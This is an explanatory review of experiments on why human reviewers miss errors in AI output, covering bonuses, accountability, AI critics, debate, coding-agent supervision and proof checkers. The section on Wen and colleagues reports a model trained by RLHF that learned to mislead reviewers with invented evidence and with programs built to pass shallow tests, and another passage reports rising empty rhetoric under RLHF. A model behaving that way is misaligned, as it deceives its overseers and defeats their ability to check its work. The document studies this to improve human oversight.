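### What practice says about the capacity limit

In a later round, Jain and colleagues recruited from the same pool of reviewers, who by then had more experience with this task and with fact-checking for other teams. Unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, closing about 60% of the original gap with the AI, and accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1%.

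The selected evidence no longer made a significant difference. The display that added the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence now lowered overall accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. So help that suits beginners can become useless or harmful as they improve.

The researchers took the majority verdict of three reviewers with special training in fact-checking as the correct answer, so the original 75.1% does not show the limit of what people can do. The AI's higher score means only that it matched the trained reviewers' verdict more often than untrained people did.

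It is harder to say whether the first score was close to these reviewers' limit at the time. Practice raised that limit if it taught them to search better or read sources more critically. But they may instead have learned how to apply the instructions, which would mean they had at first lacked information about the task. For example, reviewers were supposed to label a sentence accurate if no reputable evidence contradicted it or if it was a reasonable and widely held opinion. A newcomer could fully understand such a sentence and still mislabel it.

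Other changes could have contributed to the gain. The study did not assign people to practise at random, so weaker reviewers may have dropped out. Reviewers may also have become more or less willing to call a sentence inaccurate without getting better at telling accurate sentences from inaccurate ones.

On the difficult sentences, less experienced reviewers scored 73.3% with the selected evidence, almost the same as the 74.1% that more experienced reviewers scored without it. The experienced reviewers may have learned to find much of the evidence that the display gave beginners. When reviewers must look for their own evidence, those with less skill can end up with less information, and an employer can address this by training them or by supplying the sources.

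In the group that provided the evidence-assisted votes, individuals judged 75.1% of the difficult sentences correctly, but the majority vote was right on 84.5%. Many of the remaining mistakes were therefore ones that most reviewers avoided with the same display and similar experience.

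## Experiments that vary pay, effort and accountability

If reviewers miss errors because careful checking isn't worth the effort, they should miss fewer when the reward is better or checking is easier. The bonus in the Google DeepMind study made fact-checkers slower but not clearly more accurate. Other experiments have varied the size of the reward, the effort of checking and the reviewer's responsibility for the result.

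### A bonus for checking emissions figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, one at a time, with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and said whether it was right. The researchers had prepared these figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong. They varied three things independently, which gave eight groups:

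- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- People who marked a figure as wrong either had to enter the correct one or did not.
- Half the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, by being among the most accurate 10%.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. Four of their figures were wrong and three were right.

Neither the bonus nor errors in the AI's first three figures had a significant effect on accuracy, misses or false alarms. The lack of effect from early errors fits the theory poorly, since someone who has just seen an AI fail three times should check it more closely. But some participants may not have noticed those errors, and so could not have learned from them.

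Having to enter the correct figure made people mark fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who did not have to enter a correction. The fall in false alarms accounts for the higher accuracy, though the abstract stresses the missed errors. If the miss rate rose by three percentage points, for example, the false alarm rate would have had to fall by about nine to produce a two-point gain in accuracy. When Beck and colleagues adjusted for personal characteristics and time spent, the difference in accuracy was no longer significant, but people who had to enter corrections still marked fewer figures as wrong.

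In signal detection terms, the extra work mainly raised the criterion for objecting, because objecting took more effort. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them, so that nobody can save work by approving a figure.

The kind of error mattered far more than the bonus. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules, even though every screen included a summary of those rules. In one table the AI's figure was correct, but seeing why required knowing two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of people judged it correctly. A bonus would not help someone who had never heard of these two methods, at least not within a few minutes.

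### Why sceptics scored higher

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with less favourable attitudes missed fewer errors and were more accurate. Beck and colleagues found that these attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity.

The sceptics also raised more false alarms, so part of their advantage may have come from a greater readiness to object. That readiness helped because most of the figures were wrong. Suppose a reviewer flags an extra five percentage points of both faulty and sound items. If four of seven items are faulty, accuracy rises by 0.7 points. If only 5% are faulty, as may be more typical of a good AI, accuracy falls by 4.5 points. An employer who hired sceptics because of this result might therefore catch more errors but have lower overall accuracy.

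The researchers also did not assign participants' attitudes toward AI, and people who distrust AI may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read. No group worked without AI suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether the sceptics were better at resisting the AI or at reading tables.

### Mazes, with cheap checks and a larger bonus

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports more success with a bonus. Across five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the path the AI had supposedly taken, either highlighted on the maze or written out as directions ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

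The researchers measured how often people accepted wrong suggestions. They report the effects as model coefficients, which appear to be changes in log-odds. The odds here are the number of wrong suggestions accepted for each one rejected. The table converts the coefficients into more familiar terms, and its last column shows how each change would affect a person who had been accepting half of the wrong suggestions.

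| Change | Coefficient (95% interval) | Odds of acceptance divided by | 50% acceptance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze instead of medium, suggestion only | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) | 53 | 2% |
| Highlighted path instead of suggestion only, hard maze | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 5.7 | 15% |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions, hard maze | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 5.1 | 16% |
| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent, hard maze | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 2.5 | 28% |

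Highlighting and written directions describe the same path, but the written version is harder to check. Following fifty turns of text through a maze is tedious, whereas a line through a wall is easy to see. People with the written directions had all the information they needed to expose the error, yet they did no better than people who saw only the suggestion, because of the effort of using that information.

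Highlighting made no clear difference in easy and medium mazes. Solving an easy maze yourself takes little more effort than following the AI's line. In another group of 15 people, the part of the path beyond the wall turned blue, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. In the final experiment, people gave up more of their potential earnings for a highlighted path than for written directions, so they seem to have valued the effort it saved.

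Mazes are a favourable case, however, because a path through a wall proves that the answer is wrong. Few explanations of a medical diagnosis or a credit score could show an error so conclusively. Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier begun two similar experiments in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped both well short of the planned number of participants because no large effect had appeared. They suspect the task was too easy, since people could skim five paragraphs for a keyword.

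The experiment's design also made the bonus more likely to work. Each of 114 people solved about eight mazes at 1 cent and eight at 50 cents, so they could compare the two rates and save their effort for the better-paid half. Eight correct answers at the higher rate earned $4, as much as the usual fee for the whole session. The AI was wrong in a quarter of these mazes, so someone who accepted every suggestion could expect $3, and perfect checking would add $1. Had the AI been wrong only 1% of the time, perfect checking would have added just 4 cents. This drop in the reward for checking when errors are rare is the problem behind the proof that the cost of paying for accuracy grows as 1/p.

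### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested his model, in which a better AI lowers human effort, on 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications and judged whether each candidate's mathematical ability was above a certain threshold. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so the true test scores were known. The recruiters received their normal hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

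He randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. They practised on twelve applications with feedback, eight of them with the AI's help. The next table gives his estimates for the remaining 32 applications and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
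|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| More than 99% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent much less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, but about as long as those with no AI. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel", but it would be more accurate to say that the weaker AI slowed people down. They may have needed the extra time to reconcile its advice with their own opinion. Recruiters in every group opened about the same number of sections per application, so those who took longer did not look at significantly more of each one.

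The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is thin. The one-point gap in accuracy between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The evidence was stronger only on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, and even there the gap was at the edge of significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). In his critique *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) points out that the 85% AI would have done far better with no recruiter at all. He also notes that the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" rather than "well" and making "a few" mistakes rather than "some". This wording, rather than the AI's accuracy, may have made recruiters relax. Collins expects the difference in time to replicate, but not the difference in accuracy.

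The behavior of the group with the near-perfect AI is harder to explain as a trade-off between effort and pay. These recruiters had been told that the AI was almost never wrong and had seen this in practice. The easiest way to earn the full bonus was to accept everything. Instead they spent 19 seconds on each application and overruled the AI about 15% of the time, nearly always wrongly. Perhaps they didn't believe the stated accuracy, or felt that a recruiter who only clicks "accept" isn't doing the job. Experienced recruiters gained less than inexperienced ones from the near-perfect AI, but seemed to gain more from the 75% AI. A habit among experienced recruiters of relying on their own judgment would explain both results.

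### Having to answer for the result

Employers can also make reviewers answerable for their decisions. In a 2000 follow-up to their flight simulations, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors when told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. What people are accountable for matters, so an employer who asks reviewers to justify only their speed shouldn't expect the same benefit.

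In a study of professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect of imposed accountability. Professionals may already feel responsible, so imposing accountability may add little. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it, and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, so careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable.

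In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified friends and enemies in a combat simulation, using an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, unless they were accountable for their decisions. This result needs repeating because there were only about 13 people for each combination of reliability and accountability, if the groups were equal.

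Software design can weaken people's sense of responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency presented six possible actions, and an AI blocked up to five of them as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whichever action people chose. People with only one option felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. People could always reject every action, but they did so in only 44 of 2,800 decisions.

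An agent that pauses and asks a person to approve or reject one proposed step resembles the single-option version. If rejecting the step only stops the work, reviewers may feel they have no real choice. Faas and colleagues did not test whether people who feel less responsible also check less. Their simulated AI never blocked the right action when one existed, so the group with a single option made the best decisions.

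### Answering before the AI does

A designer can require effort instead of rewarding it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) used a task about the nutritional content of meals in photographs to test "cognitive forcing functions", such as making people decide before they see the AI's answer or making them wait for it. People did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the forcing functions made people accept fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer right ones.

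In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment with alien patients, answering before seeing the AI's recommendation reduced acceptance of poor recommendations by 15 percentage points when a timer was running. But rejecting slightly more good recommendations can cancel out this gain. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and answering first makes reviewers reject 15 percentage points more of its wrong suggestions. If they also reject 1.7 points more of its right ones, and each rejection reverses a yes-or-no answer, their overall accuracy stays about the same. Answering first is still worthwhile if a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary correction.

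Answering first also takes more time, because the reviewer has to do the whole task in every case, including the large majority in which the AI is right. A company that introduced the AI to save labour would lose much of the saving. It could require a first answer in only a random sample of cases. This would measure how well reviewers do without the AI, but it would protect them from the AI's influence only in those cases.

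### Why a bonus may fail

The bonus may have failed because it was too small or too hard to win. Beck and colleagues' participants spent an average of about nine minutes on the ten tables. At their rate of pay, the £0.75 bonus was worth three and a half minutes of work, or about 20 seconds given a one-in-ten chance of winning. Someone who doubted they could reach the top 10% had no financial reason to slow down. If this explanation is right, a larger and more certain bonus should work, as it did in the mazes. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

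Errors may also be too rare for the bonus to have much effect. In that case, the same bonus should have less effect as the AI improves, and paying reviewers to catch seeded errors should restore the effect. Rarity can't explain Beck and colleagues' result, because more than half of the figures that counted were wrong. These experiments also don't test whether a bonus loses its effect as errors become rarer. Beck and colleagues varied the AI's accuracy only on the first three figures, so everyone faced the same share of errors in the seven that counted. Dell'Acqua varied the error rate throughout but offered everyone the same bonus.

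Reviewers may also lack the skill or evidence to benefit from extra effort. A bonus should then make them slower without making them more accurate, except on errors they can recognise. The DeepMind result partly fits this pattern. Beck and colleagues report the bonus's effect only for all errors together, but they could use their existing data to test the pattern more directly, by checking whether the bonus helped with swapped digits but not with the reporting rules.

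Beck and colleagues think participants may already have been doing their best. They cite messages from participants who said they enjoyed the work, and note that people spent longer on it than expected. If people were already doing their best, a bonus should change neither speed nor accuracy. The paper does not report whether people who could win the bonus took longer, a comparison that would help distinguish this explanation from a lack of skill.

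A better experiment would vary three conditions together: the size of the bonus, how often errors occur, and whether the deciding evidence is on the screen. If the bonus worked only when the evidence was present, the first fix would be to give reviewers the information they lack. If it worked only when errors were common, the employer should change what it pays for.

### An hour online and a career

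None of these rewards resembles what a reviewer stands to gain or lose in a job. A radiologist who misses a cancer may face a lawsuit that could cost far more than any experimental bonus, but it may come years later, or never if no one traces the error to the radiologist. The threat of a lawsuit could make reviewers check more carefully or, as Vicente and Matute suggest, follow the AI for fear of blame.

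Employers also reward speed. Every day, careful checking makes it harder for a worker at a labelling firm to meet a quota, or keeps a programmer's colleagues waiting for approval, and the reviewer seldom hears about the errors it prevented. Online experiments also put some pressure on participants to work quickly, because a fixed fee pays more per hour to someone who finishes sooner. But the pressure is weaker, because slow participants don't risk a bad appraisal or a growing backlog, and they can leave after one session.

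Dell'Acqua's recruiters came closest to ordinary employment. They did familiar work for what they believed was a real client, on a platform where their record affects future contracts. But the job lasted an hour, and nobody's career depended on whether they overruled the AI. To measure the effect of job pressures, an employer would have to change quotas or the consequences of missing an error for randomly chosen teams over several months, plant known errors throughout, and count how many each team caught.

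## Experiments on work the reviewer could not do alone

Lack of ability most plausibly explains missed errors when reviewers could not have produced the work themselves. The evidence comes from tests of what people can answer alone and from experiments in which AI critics or debaters help them.

### Questions that a web search can't answer

The human results on GPQA, a test that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, are among the strongest evidence for a capacity limit. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 four-option multiple-choice questions and tried to make them impossible to look up. Rein and colleagues paid highly skilled people from outside the field to answer them. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), they spent more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access and got 34% right. People who held or were studying for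 a doctorate in the field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions they later identified as flawed.

Random guessing would score 25%. If people guessed at random whenever they couldn't work out an answer, the non-experts worked out about 12% of the answers and the experts 53% to 65%. Current AI models score higher than both groups.

The non-experts had ample time, full web access, pay and no AI suggestion to mislead them, so most of their failures fit the definition of a capacity limit. But they lacked knowledge that other people have, which an employer can supply by training or hiring. Hiring would not help with questions that no specialist can answer, and GPQA doesn't show how many such questions exist, because a chemist may miss a question that a specialist in another branch of chemistry could answer.

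GPQA also measures answering rather than reviewing. A reviewer sees the AI's answer and usually its reasoning. The reasoning makes review easier if it exposes a mistake, and harder if it makes a wrong answer sound right.

### When an AI learns to convince its reviewers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on predicted human approval, makes its wrong answers more convincing. People reviewed outputs the model had produced before and after RLHF, without being told which version had produced them.

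In one task, 35 people hired online had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They saw the passage, the model's choice and its argument. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on test cases of their own. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training | Wrong output approved, before and after training | All judgments that were wrong, before and after |
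|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, trained on chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The training barely improved the model's accuracy. In the first row, reviewers ended up choosing the wrong one of two answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

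After training, the model gave more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and they often passed all of the three to five tests a reviewer wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer tried but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program failed the reviewer's tests but passed 58.3% of the full set.

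The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests available, rather than directly for human approval. They based this on a pilot in which reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The result therefore shows what can happen when an AI learns to pass a check about as shallow as the reviewers' own.

Reviewers could probably have avoided many of their mistakes with more time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Reviewers had time to read a fifth of that, and they used all the time they had. The questions were not beyond human ability, because the correct answers came from people who had read the same passages without a time limit.

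The time limit can't explain the rise by itself, because it was the same before and after training. The training made errors harder to spot in three minutes, but there was no untimed group, so we can't tell whether they were also harder to spot in fifteen. The programmers spent an average of 558 of their 600 seconds on the trained model's output, slightly more than on the original model's. They were not trying less hard, but more time would have helped only if they had used it to write more demanding tests.

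Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding output that was actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and when their output was wrong, it misled reviewers far less often. The persuasive errors therefore came from rewarding the model for passing a weak check, and were not an inevitable result of training.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, but in a shopping task the model used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language. So satisfaction ratings can be high even when a model has become less honest, but the result doesn't show whether a careful reviewer could have noticed the misleading language.

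### What AI critics add

Reviewers who can't find an error themselves may still recognise it when someone points it out. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to find flaws in summaries of passages. Some summaries contained a flaw that another person had planted and tried to hide. Reviewers found 27% of the planted flaws on their own and 45% when they also saw up to eight AI-written criticisms.

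The reviewers already had the whole passage, so the AI gave them no new text. They had no time limit, and those with help took about as long as those without. But they were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so they could easily miss a flaw that depended on a paragraph they had skipped. With the AI's criticisms, they knew where to look. Where this made the difference, reviewers could recognise the flaw but had not found it. The experiment doesn't show how many of the remaining 55% were beyond their ability.

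*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) provides stronger evidence for a capacity limit. OpenAI's paid reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent around fifty minutes on each example, and could run the code and consult manuals. Yet ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code, both caught many more of the deliberately inserted bugs than the reviewers did, even though the other contractors who inserted them had been told to choose bugs that an AI critic would sometimes miss.

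McAleese and colleagues read the human reviews to find out why people caught fewer bugs than the model did. They thought the most important reason was that people wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments, followed by gaps in knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and then the difficulty of the bugs. The paper concludes that typical people can no longer consistently evaluate AI output without help, but its top-ranked reason may be a matter of effort. A programmer who stopped after three comments might have found a fourth problem by continuing. One could test this by paying some reviewers for each confirmed bug and measuring how much of the gap remained.

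The AI's lead may also reflect both a greater readiness to object and a better ability to tell real bugs from imaginary ones. Critics that made more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more imaginary ones. People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone. They could therefore judge at least some criticisms that they would not have thought of themselves.

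OpenAI also ran the critic on answers that a reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic claimed to find a problem, a reviewer who saw the claim agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When other reviewers re-rated answers previously judged flawless, without seeing criticisms, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged.

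### Debates for judges who have not read the story

A single critic can be wrong or dishonest. In a debate, two AI models or people argue for opposite answers and a judge decides. Supporters hope that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one, which would let a judge supervise experts who know much more than the judge does. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for an answer that is correct half the time.

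*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short extracts they quoted. Most debaters were students from New York University's debating team, and GPT-4 took their place in some sessions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar set-up with AI debaters throughout.

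| Study | Debaters or adviser | Judges with no help | With one adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | people | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | 60% | 78% | 88% |

People who can read the stories without a time limit answer at least 89% of such questions correctly, so Khan and colleagues' judges came close to that level without reading them. But the judges could have understood the stories if they had been given the text. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the strong and weak sides in their experiment differed only in access to information. The 28-point gain over unaided judges therefore provides little evidence about work that a reviewer could not understand even with all the documents.

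Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser, even though in the sessions between people debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average and advisers revealed 5.8%. The debaters' extracts were more useful because each side had a reason to quote whatever exposed the other. Judges with a single adviser made 52% of their errors because they failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Debate gave judges selected evidence, as the most successful display did for Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers, along with arguments about what that evidence meant.

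Some of the judges' remaining mistakes had little to do with ability. In debates between people, judges had missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of their wrong decisions and had stopped after a single round in 25%. The scoring encouraged stopping early by deducting points for each extra round.

Later experiments have tested judges who already hold opinions. Prior belief is a different obstacle from inability, since someone can understand an argument and still dismiss it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19, and people judged 70.1% of them correctly after a debate. AI judges given similar backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how hard it is to help people who know that an AI is usually but not always right.

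*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). But the debate group started ten points lower, so some of its gain could be regression to the mean. Accuracy on related topics also rose, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with a p-value of 1.0, this could easily be chance.

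None of these experiments shows that debate would keep working if the debaters were far more capable than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which uses AI judges, cites a 2025 study of oversight in four games. In that study, debate had the highest success rate when the gap in ability was held fixed, but every method's success rate fell as the supervised system grew stronger. If that pattern also holds for human judges, a capacity limit will matter more as AI improves, even if it explains few of the errors reviewers miss today.

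### Supervising a coding agent

The main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* tested people on faults they could investigate themselves. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each supervised a coding agent through six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a fault that made an automatic check fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a *silent defect*, a fault that the check missed.

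The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. They moved on when the check passed and they were satisfied. In one billing task, the program had a silent defect: it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero total.

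Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which a result was available. The rate ranged from 75% for the billing fault to 8% for a scheduling program that merged classes when one began just as another ended. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants left a silent defect in place, they still rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

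The researchers used the recorded tests, messages and edits to work out where each review had stopped:

| What the participant did | Number of silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested particular requirements, but not the faulty one | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the fault, but misread it | 5 |
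| Recognised the fault, but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced a result that would have exposed the fault. Only five came from misreading a result. When participants did produce a revealing result, they recognised the fault in 30 of 35 cases (86%). Of the four steps in catching an error, getting the evidence was the weakest. But the participants who never produced a revealing result might have recognised the fault less often even if they had seen one, because people who think of a good test are probably also better at interpreting the result.

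Reviewers may fail to test because they lack skill, since testing requires knowing what could go wrong. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These figures are imprecise because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the association between programming level and defects fixed was statistically significant. People who often delegated work to AI agents were no better at catching the agents' mistakes.

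Skill was not the only cause. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second half, although they can't have become much better programmers in so short a time. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but they recognised significantly more of the faults. Seeing their own failures may have taught them what kind of fault to expect. There was no comparison group without feedback, so practice with the tasks could also have contributed.

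Participants who had just seen a visible failure fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the next task. When a correct task came between the failure and the defect, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the earlier finding that people become less watchful when errors seem rare.

Effort probably mattered too. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they did not, although the longer time includes making the repair. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more if the result had mattered. The experiment did not vary rewards, so we can't tell how much of the 61% miss rate would remain if participants had a strong reason to try.

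The experiment also didn't test whether participants could have written the programs themselves. They may not have needed that skill, since someone who couldn't write the billing program could still know that a refund should cancel a charge.

### Answers that are easy to check

Mathematics provides a more extreme example of work that people can check but could not produce. The Jacobian conjecture is a long-standing problem about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. Each map has a Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from the map's derivatives. The conjecture is that if this determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can reverse the first.

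By July 2026, mathematicians had a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's model Fable. A reader can check such a counterexample by computing the determinant, confirming that it is constant, and verifying that the map sends two different points to the same point. Such a map has no inverse, because the inverse would have to send one point back to two places. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that month that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify, though brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. Mathematicians had failed to settle the problem for decades, but checking the answer took only routine algebra.

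A long proof is harder to check than a counterexample, because one wrong step can invalidate it. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) argues that checking a research paper may not be much easier than writing it. It describes a hypothetical AI that writes 100 papers a day, of which 99 are correct. A reader who doesn't know which one is wrong has to check them all before relying on any. Both senses of cognitive capacity limit review here, because few people can follow such papers, and those who can could not read 100 a day.

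Checking an AI critic's work involves a similar asymmetry. A reviewer can often quickly confirm a specific criticism, such as a claim that line 12 of a program ignores refunds. But if the critic finds nothing, the reviewer must either trust it or search the whole program.

### What proof checkers contribute

Software can take over the step-by-step checking if a person or an AI writes the proof in a formal language. Lean, a widely used program of this kind, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. Unlike a human reader, it doesn't get tired or skip a step that looks familiar.

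In November 2026, an AI system at the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists it is named after, reported that the proof had a Lean certificate and that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. The certificate established that the steps were valid without relying on anyone's attention, and the experts' review showed that people could still follow an argument found by an AI.

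A proof checker does not confirm that the formal statement means what its authors intended. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes theorems from 50 papers that researchers translated into formal language by hand and then reviewed. AI audits later found mistakes that the researchers had missed in 11 of the 50 translations. They had missed them even though a theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof. In seven others, the audits found that the original paper had left out an assumption without which the theorem was false. The researchers then examined the AI's findings and corrected the mistakes, so, as with the planted flaws in summaries, people could confirm errors that they had failed to find.

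*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI verifier called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven AI-generated preprints from OpenAI, which the company's internal review had overlooked. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the preprints' main conclusions survived revision. AI reviewers also overlook errors. In another AI-assisted proof, three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing before OSVerify caught an error that broke the argument.

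*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined assessments of a collection of OpenAI's results and found no confirmed serious error that remained uncorrected. It also notes that a formal proof establishes only the statement that someone encoded, and does not mean that human reviewers have reconstructed the argument written in ordinary language. Someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true can therefore check the formal statement and leave the proof to Lean. A doctor reviewing a diagnosis cannot do the same, because no formal rules determine whether the diagnosis is right.

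## Studies of how far reviewers agree with one another

When no answer key or proof checker exists, researchers often ask several people to judge the same output and count how often they agree. Low agreement doesn't prove that the work is too hard to judge, nor does high agreement prove that people judge it well, because people can disagree about an easy question or all make the same mistake.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

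Raw agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It can be high just because one verdict is much more common than any other. Suppose two reviewers each approve 95% of items and agree on 91%. If they approved items at random at that rate, they would both approve 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% and both reject 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they would agree on 90.5% by chance.

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

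κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Here kappa is (0.91 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.05. Out of 1,000 items, each reviewer rejects 50, but they both reject only 5, so when one reviewer rejects an item, the other has a one-in-ten chance of rejecting it too.

*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) explains that when one verdict dominates, small changes in agreement can swing kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, widely and even below zero. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checking annotations agreed 92.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.067 because they marked nearly everything as correct. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), experts judging whether an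 AI had made something up gave the same verdict on 74% of answers, yet a version of kappa for several reviewers was negative. Only 82 answers in that study had more than one reviewer.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and many researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. In the example, that estimate is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%, so AC1 is 0.90. AC1 is high because the reviewers agree that most items are sound. Kappa is low because they hardly agree on which items are faulty, and that matters more when their job is to catch errors.

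### How often people agree about AI output

In 2022, OpenAI reported that the people who compared answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anthropic reported that its researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time.

Experts with far more time do not agree much more often. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals from 44 occupations to compare unlabelled pieces of work from their own field, some by AI models and some by human experts. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The graders agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. They agreed most when the AI was weak, because its work was easier to tell from the human's. Agreement can therefore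 fall as AI improves, even if reviewers are as able as before.

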